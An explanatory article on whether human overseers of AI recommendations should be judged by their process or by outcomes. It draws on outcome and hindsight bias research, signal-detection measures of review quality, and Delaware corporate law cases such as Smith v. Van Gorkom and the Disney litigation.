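# Process-based and outcome-based standards for human oversight of AI recommendations

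## What does it mean to judge an overseer by process or by outcome?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person monitor what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In a common arrangement, the system makes a recommendation and a person, the overseer, makes the final decision, with the authority and the duty to accept, change or reject the recommendation. When the decision goes badly, a court, a regulator or an employer has to work out whether the overseer is to blame. They can look at how the overseer reached the decision, which is a process-based standard, or at what the decision led to, which is an outcome-based standard.

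*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates oversight with a tool that searches CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. Suppose that at each of two hospitals the tool misses a bleed, a radiologist approves its report, and the patient suffers brain damage overnight. At one, Dr. Reyes goes through the images slice by slice, compares them with the notes on the patient's fall, and misses a faint bleed that many competent radiologists would miss. At the other, Dr. Holt clicks "approve" after three seconds. Both files contain the sentence "Images reviewed, agree with AI" because the software inserts it whenever anyone clicks "approve".

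Reyes and Holt did equally badly by an outcome-based standard. Holt also approved forty other scans the same way that morning, and nobody has a complaint about those because the tool happened to be right. By a process-based standard, Reyes did what anyone could reasonably ask, and Holt failed forty-one times. But applying that standard requires knowing what Holt did in those three seconds, which the file doesn't show.

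### The forms the two standards take in law

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes pure process accountability as answering for one's efforts, with minimal regard for the results, and pure outcome accountability as answering for the results, with minimal regard for how one got them. Most real systems combine the two, and the law has several such hybrids. The table applies four legal forms to the two radiologists.

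| Legal form | What settles the case | Dr. Reyes | Dr. Holt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | Whether the decision caused harm | Liable | Liable |
| Negligence | Whether the overseer took reasonable care, given what was knowable at the time | Not liable | Liable |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Whether the patient can disprove the care that the record suggests | Not liable | Liable only if the patient finds evidence of the three-second click |
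| Conclusive safe harbor | Whether the overseer completed the listed steps | Not liable | Not liable, if a click completes the steps |

Strict liability is the closest the law comes to a pure outcome standard. Negligence needs a bad outcome before anyone can sue, but fault depends on conduct. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) explains that an American plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Courts often describe reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a person is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the injury (P) multiplied by its size (L). For Holt, B is a few minutes of looking, P is the chance that the tool has missed a bleed that a proper look would find, and L is brain damage. The judge or jury must use the P that a sensible person would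 have estimated beforehand.

A safe harbor is a rule that removes or reduces liability for anyone who follows stated steps, whatever the result. A conclusive safe harbor ends the case once the overseer shows that they followed the steps. A rebuttable presumption gives weaker protection, because the injured party can still present evidence that the overseer did not really take care. The business judgment rule, which keeps American courts from second-guessing company directors, is a rebuttable presumption.

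Lawmakers have not settled how much of this to build into AI law. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have put a duty of reasonable care on companies that develop or deploy high-risk systems, but the state replaced it before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new statute has no such duty but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. These duties fall on companies, not on the individual reviewer.

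As Patil and colleagues report it, the case for process-based standards is mostly about fairness and control. Supporters argue that people can choose how they work but often can't choose how things turn out, so punishing them for results rewards the lucky. Supporters of outcome-based standards reply that pressure for results makes people find ways to control what looked uncontrollable. They add that process accountability can become a ritual, with employees excusing poor results by saying they followed best practice. Each side identifies a weakness in the other's evidence, because a good decision can lead to a bad result and someone can follow a good-looking procedure without thinking.

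### Why one bad outcome is weak evidence

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the decision-maker had the same information. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They had every fact that the physician had, including the 8% risk, so the death gave them no new evidence about the quality of his thinking.

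Twenty students is a small sample, and each of them saw both versions, so some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) fixed both problems by recruiting 707 people online and showing each of them only one version. After exclusions, 692 remained. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Among participants who said that outcomes should *not* count, it was still 0.64.

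Hindsight bias is a separate mistake in which people who know that something happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how this bias affects negligence judgments. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates evidence about a drawbridge in Duluth. A winter operator would cost the city $100,000 a year and would prevent a flood costing $1,000,000, so on Hand's formula the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the students who acted as a planning committee before any flood, 24% wanted to hire the operator. Of those who acted as jurors after a flood, 57% held the city liable for not having hired one. In one version of the trial, the judge warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events could have gone, but this made almost no difference (56.0%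 found the city liable, against 57.7% without the warning).

These were students deciding alone, without a real jury's deliberation, and the researchers did not instruct them on the burden of proof. Professional training does not seem to remove the bias, though. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes research that found it in judges too. It offers one explanation, that people looking for the cause of an event concentrate on whatever pointed towards it and give little weight to the rest.

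Outcomes can still be evidence of how good a decision was. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, complains that writers on hindsight bias have failed to distinguish it from the rational use of outcomes to infer what someone else probably knew or believed. Baron and Hershey also accept that outcomes can be informative. Their students had all the facts, but when a judge lacks some of them, as outside judges usually do, a bad result is a reasonable first clue to a bad decision.

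According to *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016), a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision to the extent that bad decisions produce such outcomes more often than good ones do. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the outcome after a bad decision by its probability after a good one. A rational judge multiplies the prior odds that the decision was bad by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the outcome is not evidence either way, and the higher it is above 1, the more the outcome counts against the decision-maker.

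Courts disagree about this. In *Sherrod v. Berry*, one of Wittlin's examples, a police officer shot a driver who, by the officer's account, had reached quickly into his coat. A search found no weapon. The majority of a federal appeals court held in 1988 that the absence of a weapon was irrelevant, because the officer could not have known about it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide what movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer. Wittlin thinks courts should admit such evidence more often than they do. The same argument applies to the two radiologists. If the bleed turns out to be large and obvious, that is some reason to doubt that the person who approved the report looked at the scan.

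There is also a case for courts to ignore weak evidence of carelessness. Engert and Goldluecke modelled managers who face liability when a court sees an imperfect signal that they were careless. They found that the court does better to ignore a very noisy signal, because liability would then expose even careful managers to too much risk. They offer this as an economic reason for the leniency of the business judgment rule.

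### Why a good record is weak evidence too

The likelihood ratio also applies to paperwork. A record is good evidence of care only if careful overseers produce it more often than careless ones. In the example, Reyes and Holt have identical files, so the ratio is 1 and the sentence "Images reviewed" provides no evidence of care, even though it is true in Reyes's case.

Some data from medicine show how far a record can differ from what a person did. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared the electronic notes of nine emergency physicians in training with what observers saw them do in 180 patient encounters. The observers could confirm 38.5% of the symptom groups the doctors recorded asking about and 53.2% of the body systems they recorded examining. Nine trainees are too few to support a general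 rate, and the researchers say only that some documentation may not accurately represent what the doctors did. The study did not involve AI.

Even with a truthful record, Holt could open every image, scroll to the end and log four minutes of viewing time, and still approve whatever the tool reported. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how organizations treat the formal presence of a human reviewer as proof of control, even though review turns into confirmation under pressure. It recommends checking whether reviewers' overrides are good and whether reviewers could change outcomes. These checks require a definition of effective review that does not depend on the record.

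### Telling real scrutiny from box-ticking

Official and academic definitions of effective oversight refer to results that can be quantified. Gaube and colleagues define it as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator of the EU's own institutions, defines it as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

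Review counts as real scrutiny if acceptance depends on whether the recommendation is right. It is box-ticking if it leaves a record but does not change which recommendations the overseer accepts. Three quantities separate them:

- the AI error rate, *q*: the share of recommendations that are wrong
- the catch rate, *s*: the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer rejects
- the false override rate, *f*: the share of correct recommendations that the overseer wrongly rejects

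The share of decisions that are still wrong after review is then

*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

The left-hand term counts the AI's mistakes that get past the overseer, and the right-hand term counts the mistakes the overseer adds. The formula assumes that every wrongful override causes an error and that every catch leads to the right decision. These assumptions are natural for a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a bleed, but less safe where an overseer can replace one wrong answer with another.

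If an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 100 wrong (*q* = 10%), an overseer who catches half of those errors (*s* = 50%) lets 50 through. If the overseer also wrongly rejects 27 of the 900 correct recommendations (*f* = 3%), the total is 77 errors, compared with 100 if the overseer approved everything. These figures are illustrative. We need experiments to measure how often real reviewers catch errors and how much automation bias (the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other evidence) lowers *s*.

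Catching half of the AI's mistakes thus reduces total errors by less than a quarter, because the overseer's own mistakes offset much of the gain. If the AI's error rate *q* is 10%, review reduces the total only if the catch rate *s* is more than nine times the false rejection rate *f*. At a catch rate of 50%, review stops reducing total errors once the overseer wrongly rejects about 5.6% of the correct recommendations.

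The number of overrides doesn't show whether an overseer is really scrutinizing recommendations. The overseer in the example rejects 77 recommendations, 50 rightly and 27 wrongly. (The number of remaining errors is also 77, by coincidence.) Someone who rejected 77 at random would have the same override rate, but would catch only about 8 of the AI's mistakes and wrongly reject about 69 correct recommendations. That would leave roughly 162 errors, far more than if the overseer had approved every recommendation.

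This is a problem in signal detection, the theory of telling a signal from noise, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply to overseers in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses it to score how well people check AI-assisted work. Sensitivity is measured by *d′* = Φ⁻¹(*s*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*), where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The overseer in the example has a *d′* of about 1.9, and the random rejecter has 0. According to the 2026 paper, a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion, since a person can catch every error by rejecting everything. How suspicious an overseer should be depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed bleed is much worse than a needless second look, so a radiologist should reject on slighter evidence than if the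 two mistakes were equally harmful.

In the worked example, Wittlin's likelihood ratio is about 1.3, because a randomly chosen decision is wrong 10% of the time if the overseer signs everything and 7.7% if the overseer scrutinizes. A judge who started at even odds should then put the probability of box-ticking at 56%. If the judge also knows that the error was an AI mistake which the overseer accepted, as with the missed bleed, the comparison is 100 against 50. The ratio is then 2 and the probability rises to two in three, so if the judge punished overseers on this evidence, one in three of them would have been doing real scrutiny.

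Outcomes are much more informative over many decisions than over a few. Over 1,000 decisions, chance typically moves the error count by about nine in either direction, so expected counts of 77 and 100 are reasonably easy to tell apart. Over 20 decisions, the expected counts are 1.5 and 2, which are too close to tell apart. Wittlin similarly distinguishes a single outcome from a large, representative sample, from which an expert can draw firm conclusions.

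### Reliance graded by outcome and by strategy

The same distinction arises in research on AI advice. Researchers want people to show "appropriate reliance", which many define as accepting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues against it because nobody can apply it until the outcome is known, and because it can give opposite verdicts on identical conduct. In the paper's example, two bank loan applications have identical details, and the AI advises that each borrower is unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded definition, the loan officer was right to rely on the AI for the first application and wrong for the second, though nothing distinguished them at the time.

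Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person relies appropriately by accepting the recommendation when the AI can be expected to do better than the person would, and rejecting it otherwise. This expectation may rest on the AI's track record alone or also on the case at hand. An experienced photographer, for example, normally trusts a camera's automatic exposure but overrides it in snow, where it tends to fail. Relying on the track record alone can never make the pair perform better than its stronger member. The pair can do better only if the person recognizes cases where the AI is likely to fail, as the photographer does in snow.

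Outcome grades can also be misleadingly high. In another of their examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time on an image-labelling task, but its explanations let people see at once when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, and Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, both accept the AI's correct answers and otherwise work out the label themselves. Both get near-perfect outcome grades for reliance, but Avery ends up with 82% accuracy and Blake with 55%.

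In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also object to the outcome-graded definition because it mixes up two failures. A person may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or may follow it about as often as is sensible but in the wrong cases. They measure each failure by the payoff lost compared with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The random rejecter above commits both failures, because someone with no idea which recommendations are wrong does best by rejecting none of them.

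Strategy-graded reliance is a process-based standard because it judges a choice by what the person could know at the time, but it does not always favor deliberation. Fok and Weld describe a task on which the human has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. They argue that an unsure human should accept the AI's recommendation, and did nothing inappropriate if it later proves wrong. But a person who does this in every case has a catch rate of zero, which counts as box-ticking on the test above. Rewarding visible deliberation and rewarding the best strategy encourage the same conduct only while the overseer has some ability to tell when the AI is wrong.

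## How does the business judgment rule treat careful decisions that end badly?

Courts have judged company directors by a process-based standard for more than a century. Directors are a kind of overseer, because they rarely run the business themselves and spend much of their time approving or rejecting what executives and hired advisers recommend. When a decision loses money, shareholders can bring a derivative suit, a claim against the directors on the company's behalf. The leading cases come from Delaware, the legal home of most large American public companies. A judge in its Court of Chancery tries them without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

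The business judgment rule is the presumption that directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. While the presumption stands, the court does not ask whether the decision was good. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls the rule the centerpiece of the state's corporation law and says it applies even if the decision later proves unwise. Directors who decide carefully and lose a lot of money are therefore in the same position as Dr. Reyes, who read the scan properly but missed the bleed.

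### What a plaintiff has to show

The rule is a presumption in the directors' favor, so the plaintiff has to bring evidence against them. A plaintiff can show that most of the directors had a conflict of interest, that they acted in bad faith, or that they failed to inform themselves before deciding. As a last resort, a plaintiff can claim waste, which means the deal was so lopsided that no reasonable businessperson would have agreed to it, but plaintiffs rarely win on that ground.

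A plaintiff who claims that directors gathered too little information must prove gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. Delaware's judges have described gross negligence in several ways. In one older case, the court asked whether the directors had so little information that they passed "an unintelligent and unadvised judgment", and in another, whether they had acted recklessly and outside the bounds of reason. The State of Delaware describes it as a drastic departure from the conduct expected of a careful fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to act for others). In terms of Learned Hand's formula, a director who skips a precaution whose benefit only just outweighed its burden is negligent but not grossly negligent. Judges look at how long the directors had with the information, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice.

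The plaintiff was not in the boardroom, so most of this evidence has to come from documents. Delaware lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records before they sue. In a 2003 opinion in the Disney litigation, the Delaware Court of Chancery remarked that such a request might have prevented much expensive procedural wrangling. Directors defend themselves with the same minutes, slides and memos. They start with the presumption whatever their records look like, but both sides use the records to argue over whether they should keep it.

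### Why courts hold back

Hindsight bias is one reason for the rule. A court that reviewed the merits of every failed merger could make the same mistake as Kamin and Rachlinski's mock jurors, who knew the flood had happened.

Courts also explain the rule by saying that judges lack business expertise. This can't be the whole explanation, because judges also lack medical expertise, yet they try malpractice cases with the help of expert witnesses. Courts may treat the two differently because surgeons repeat the same operations and have agreed standards for them, whereas a company usually sells itself only once.

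The remaining reason is that directors who fear liability will avoid risks that their shareholders want them to take. Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery made this argument in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996). In an invented example, a project costs $100 million and has a 60% chance of returning $250 million and a 40% chance of returning nothing. On average it makes $50 million, so shareholders, who can spread their money over many companies, want the directors to go ahead. A director who owns 0.1% of the company gains $50,000 on average. Suppose that courts wrongly find carelessness in 5% of failed projects and make the director repay the whole loss. The director's expected liability is 40% × 5% × $100 million, or $2 million, which is forty times the expected gain, so the director would turn the project down.

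This argument works less well for someone like a radiologist, because a patient can't offset a missed bleed the way shareholders can offset one company's failure with another's success. But the hindsight argument applies to almost any overseer.

### A careless decision with a good price

The best-known case about the rule, the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), involves the reverse situation, a careless decision that ended well. Directors who had sold their company at a large premium lost the rule's protection because of how they made the decision. Stephen Bainbridge, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom Revisited* (2008), called the ruling arguably the most important corporate law decision of the 20th century.

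Trans Union leased railcars and had more tax credits than it could use. In early September 1980, its chief financial officer, Donald Romans, reported rough figures for a leveraged buyout, in which a buyer borrows most of the price and repays it from the company's cash flow. A price of $50 a share looked very easy to finance and $60 very difficult. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, who was close to retirement, said he would accept $55 for his own shares. He had a finance executive check whether a buyer could repay the debt at that price, and on September 13 he proposed it to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. The $55 was an estimate of what a buyer could finance, and nobody had worked out what the company was worth.

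Pritzker wanted an answer by the evening of Sunday, September 21. On Friday, Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was about, and he did not invite the company's investment bank. An hour before the meeting he told the senior managers about the deal, and nearly all of them opposed it. He then spoke to the board for twenty minutes. The directors had no written summary and no valuation, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them. Van Gorkom didn't mention that he had suggested the $55 price himself, or how he had chosen it. By the directors' account, a lawyer warned them that shareholders might sue if they refused the offer. Romans told them he thought $55 was at the low end of the fair range.

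The board approved the merger after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

The merger was not obviously bad for shareholders. The price was 48% above the last closing price and 39% above the highest price of the previous six years, and holders of 69.9% of the shares voted for it. The Court of Chancery ruled for the directors, but the Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two and held the board grossly negligent. The directors had not found out about Van Gorkom's part in setting the price, did not know what the company was worth, and had approved its sale in two hours without advance notice, though there was no emergency.

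The Delaware Supreme Court majority gave the premium little weight because it was measured against the market price, which the directors believed was too low. The majority also noted that no director asked Romans why he put $55 at the bottom of his range, asked to see his study, or asked whether his department could value the company in the 36 hours that remained. If asked, the majority said, he would presumably have answered that his figures were rough and tested only whether a buyout was affordable. The directors did not really scrutinize the price, because they had no way of telling whether it was right.

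The directors also lost because of their records. They testified that they had insisted on the right to accept a better offer and the right to share confidential information with other bidders, but neither condition appeared in the minutes. They never produced the original agreement or called the lawyer to testify, so the court inferred that this evidence would have hurt them. In a footnote, the majority said that a board need not read every contract word for word, but must have "credible contemporary evidence" that it knew what it was doing. It added that the law does not require a fairness opinion, although Bebchuk and Kahan, in *Fairness Opinions*, read the decision as emphasizing the lack of one.

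Justice McNeilly, dissenting, compared the majority opinion to "an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury". The five inside directors had worked for Trans Union for a combined 116 years, and one outside director had taken part in more than thirty takeovers. The board had reviewed a five-year forecast in July and a consultants' study in August. Afterwards, an investment bank approached about 150 companies, and none made a firm offer above $55. Justice Christie, in a much shorter dissent, also thought the record as a whole entitled the board to the rule's protection.

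The majority answered some of this well. Nobody mentioned the forecast or the study at the meeting, and neither was a valuation. The search for other bidders was also less open than it sounds. In October, Van Gorkom signed amendments without reviewing them, and these allowed Trans Union to leave the deal only for a completed or definitive agreement with someone else. General Electric's credit company was prepared to offer $2 to $5 more per share but needed another 60 to 90 days. McNeilly's point about experience is harder to dismiss. Someone who has sat on a board for 18 years may need less explanation than an outsider would, and a standard based on documents and hours will tend to give too little weight to what a person already knows.

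The directors' process determined whether they had breached their duty, but the damages depended on what the shares had been worth. The plaintiffs had not claimed that $55 was grossly inadequate, and the Supreme Court did not decide the shares' value. It told the Court of Chancery to work out their fair value on September 20 and to award damages if that was above $55. The plaintiffs' class held about 12.7 million shares, so a fair value of $60, for example, would have cost the directors about $64 million.

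### The legislature's reply

Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* says the decision caused an uproar, with a steep rise in the cost of directors' liability insurance. In 1986, the Delaware legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which lets a company adopt a charter clause that removes directors' personal liability for money damages when they breach the duty of care. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts in bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends, or deals from which a director took an improper personal benefit. Since 2022, companies have also been able to protect certain senior officers, but only against direct claims by shareholders. A company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, can still recover damages from a careless officer.

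With such a clause, Trans Union's directors would probably have owed no damages for the September meeting, since nobody accused them of fraud, bad faith or self-dealing. In one respect the clause protects directors more than a safe harbor would, because a director who skips every step still owes no damages if the failure was merely careless. Under a similar clause, Dr. Holt, the radiologist who approved a scan in three seconds, would be as protected from damages as Dr. Reyes unless a patient could prove bad faith.

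Some incentive to take care remains. The clause applies only to money damages, so a court can still stop a badly prepared deal before it closes. The duty of care also still exists, and the law firm Mintz points out that advisers can be liable for helping an officer breach it even when the clause protects the officer. Directors may also want to protect their reputations and avoid years of litigation. But these pressures fall mainly on decisions that somebody challenges, and damages now depend mainly on whether directors acted in bad faith rather than whether they were careless.

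### Relying on experts

Directors can also defend themselves by saying they followed expert advice. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code says that directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on "any other person" if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the person was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. Whether an AI system could count as such a person is a separate question. The version in force at the time of *Van Gorkom* listed fewer sources, including accountants and appraisers but not outside lawyers.

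Trans Union's directors argued that they had relied on a report, but the Delaware Supreme Court rejected this defense. It held that their chairman's talk about a merger agreement he had not read did not qualify as a report, and that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". The directors could give some weight to his opinion of the price only if he had reached it on a sound basis, which they could have tested by asking a few questions.

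The court was more protective in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an early round of the Disney litigation, where an outside expert had advised on an executive's pay. As LexPlug's *Brehm v. Eisner* summarizes the rule, shareholders must allege particular facts showing that the directors' reliance was not in good faith or was otherwise grossly negligent. The court gave six examples of what such facts could show:

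- The directors did not in fact rely on the expert.
- They did not rely in good faith.
- They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's professional competence.
- Nobody took reasonable care in selecting the expert, and the directors were responsible for that.
- The directors missed an important and available fact that was so obvious that it was grossly negligent to ignore it, whatever the expert said.
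- The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The business judgment rule protects directors who carefully choose a competent expert and believe the expert's advice, even when that advice is wrong, unless they should have noticed the gap in it themselves. In *Brehm*, the expert later said publicly that he wished someone had calculated what the executive could receive if he left early. The court decided that this statement did not defeat the directors' reliance on the expert.

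The limits of the protection are still debated. Uebler argues in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that directors with a personal interest in a decision should also have the defense if they rely reasonably and in good faith. The Shareholder Forum (2014) argues that the Court of Chancery's reading of the statute in *Rural Metro* leaves a gap in the protection of conscientious directors, who might expect "fully protected" to cover their reputations as well as their money.

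### A poor process that was good enough

Disney hired Michael Ovitz, a powerful Hollywood agent, as its president in 1995 and dismissed him without cause after fourteen months. He left with about $130 million under his contract. Shareholders sued in January 1997, and the case went to a 37-day trial after several rounds of litigation. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the verdict for every defendant in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006).

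The formal process was unimpressive. The board's compensation committee met for one hour on September 26, 1995, with other business on the agenda, and had a term sheet instead of the draft contract. Disney had announced the hiring six weeks earlier. The committee's chairman, Irwin Russell, had warned in a written study that the proposed contract's stock options would exceed normal standards and attract strong criticism, but he gave the study only to Ovitz and Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner.

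But much of the work had happened outside the meeting. Russell had brought in Graef Crystal, a pay consultant, and Raymond Watson, a committee member who had helped design earlier executives' contracts. The three met on August 10 and calculated what the options would be worth under different assumptions. Crystal estimated that the package was worth about $23.6 million a year, roughly what Ovitz already earned. He also objected to a $50 million guarantee, which Disney later removed for tax reasons. Watson made his own spreadsheets and testified that he took the committee through them. The three men knew a good deal about the contract, unlike Trans Union's directors, who had known almost nothing about the sale price.

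The minutes recorded little of this. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Business Judgment Safe Harbour*, the court found the committee's process far short of best practice and focused on its failure to document work outside its meetings. The judges relied on testimony to fill some of the gaps. The plaintiffs complained that no document from the time showed what Eisner had told other directors by telephone, but the Delaware Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's finding that the calls took place, because seven directors had testified about them and Eisner's telephone log supported their account.

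A better record would still have saved the directors a lot of trouble. The court described a sheet listing what Ovitz would receive if he left in various circumstances. FW Cook (2006), a pay consultancy, read the ruling as treating such a sheet as conclusive evidence that a committee was adequately informed. The sheet might also have improved the directors' decision, because everyone voting would have seen the cost of an early dismissal.

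Disney had a charter clause under section 102(b)(7), so the shareholders also argued that deciding without enough information was bad faith. Perkins Coie (2006) reported that the court rejected this argument because bad faith requires more than gross negligence, such as intentionally neglecting a duty or consciously disregarding one's responsibilities. Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* notes that the court first found that the directors had met the ordinary standard of care, despite the thin minutes and the $130 million, and did not rest its decision on the charter clause.

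### When courts look behind a tidy record

Boards sometimes have the opposite problem, with a record that looks better than what they did. After shareholders had sued, Trans Union's directors met again on January 26, 1981. Their minutes describe a review "at great length" of the deal's history, followed by a unanimous vote to keep recommending it. The Delaware Supreme Court was not persuaded. According to the minutes, the directors had considered recommending the merger, opposing it or staying neutral, but Delaware law ruled out the last two while the company remained bound by the agreement. They could only recommend the deal or try to get out of it, and getting out would have risked a suit from Pritzker.

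The standard of review largely determines how closely a court examines a decision. The table lists the tests Delaware courts applied in the cases discussed here.

| Kind of case | What the court asks | Who has to prove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision by directors without a conflict | Were the directors grossly negligent in informing themselves, or did they act in bad faith? | The shareholders |
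| Deal with a controlling shareholder | Were the bargaining and the price entirely fair? | The defendants, unless an effective independent committee or an informed vote of the other shareholders shifts the burden |
| Failure to oversee the company | Did the directors act in bad faith by setting up no reporting system, or by consciously ignoring the one they had? | The shareholders |

In *Southern Peru* (Court of Chancery, 2011), Grupo México was the controlling shareholder of Southern Peru, a listed copper company, and also controlled Minera, a private mining business. It wanted Southern Peru to buy Minera for about $3.1 billion in Southern Peru shares. Southern Peru set up a committee of independent directors, which hired Goldman Sachs and experienced lawyers and worked for about eight months. Formally, the committee did everything that Trans Union's board had failed to do.

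Goldman's early analysis valued Minera far below the asking price. The committee and its advisers looked for ways to make the figures support that price rather than refuse the deal, and switched to a method of comparison that valued Southern Peru's own shares below their market price. Chancellor Leo Strine found that the committee had a "controlled mindset", meaning that it treated Grupo México's proposal as the only deal available and tried to justify it. He held the deal unfair and awarded $1.347 billion, or more than $2 billion with interest. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2012.

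Under the ordinary business judgment rule, those eight months of meetings would probably have ended the case. The committee's work was not enough here because the entire fairness test let the judge compare the price with the advisers' own numbers. The committee members paid nothing, since they had a charter clause like Disney's and left the case before trial. Delaware has since created safe harbors for some deals of this kind.

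Oversight claims concern what a board failed to monitor. They are called *Caremark* claims after a 1996 case in which Chancellor Allen approved a settlement over a health company's illegal payments to doctors. Matera (2026) explains in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that directors are liable if they fail to set up any system for reporting problems, or have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Both grounds require bad faith, which makes the claims difficult to win but also means that a charter clause limiting directors' liability does not protect those who lose.

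In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders said that the bank's directors had ignored public warnings about the subprime mortgages on which it lost billions. The Court of Chancery dismissed these claims because the bank had a system for monitoring risk and the warnings were mostly general signs of trouble in the economy. It treated the complaint as an attempt to hold directors liable for business decisions that looked bad in hindsight. (A separate claim, that the departing chief executive's exit package was waste, survived.)

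Shareholders had more success when the danger was to people's lives. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly reported to the board on its operations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case proceed, because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The board had no committee for the subject and no regular time to discuss it, and its minutes showed no sign that managers had passed on the warnings they received.

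*Boeing* (2021) followed the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people. The Court of Chancery again let the shareholders' suit proceed. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the minutes showed no regular board discussion of it before the second crash. Both rulings came before trial, when a court must accept the plaintiffs' well-supported allegations and draw reasonable inferences in their favor, so neither ruling found that the directors had acted in bad faith.

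Silence in the minutes can be much better evidence than a reassuring sentence. Suppose that 90% of boards that seriously discuss safety record the discussion, and that boards that don't discuss it record nothing. Silent minutes are then ten times as likely to come from an inattentive board as from an attentive one. But company lawyers also read these court decisions, and may prompt inattentive boards to add a line about safety to their minutes. If 80% of those boards do so, silence becomes only twice as likely from an inattentive board, and the line is almost no evidence that the board seriously discussed safety.

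## Did rewarding procedure in corporate law change decisions or only paperwork?

Boards and their lawyers adapt to whatever courts reward. Researchers have studied whether decisions also improve, looking at bankers' fairness opinions, votes by minority shareholders, and fund managers' use of voting advice. In all three, the law protected people who took a certain step, while others bore most of the loss from a bad decision.

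### Fairness opinions after *Van Gorkom*

A fairness opinion is a statement by an adviser, usually an investment bank, that a deal price is fair from a financial point of view. The company pays for the opinion, and the adviser supports it with a valuation of the company. *Van Gorkom* did not make fairness opinions compulsory, but according to Shaffer's *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, practitioners have considered them effectively mandatory for a target's directors ever since. They give directors the valuation that Trans Union's board lacked.

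Critics doubted that fairness opinions would help. Bebchuk and Kahan argued in 1989 that "fair" has no settled meaning and that valuation leaves a banker many choices, so a banker who wants the managers' goodwill can usually find a way to support their deal. Banks often earn much of their fee only if the deal closes, which gives them another reason to call it fair. Shaffer reports the further objection that directors of a listed company can already compare the offer with the market price and gain little even from an honest valuation.

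*Are fairness opinions fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) examined mergers and acquisitions from 1994 to 2003, in which 80% of targets and 37% of acquirers had a fairness opinion. Deal outcomes were no different when the target had one. When the acquirer had one, the premium was lower, and lower still when several advisers gave opinions.

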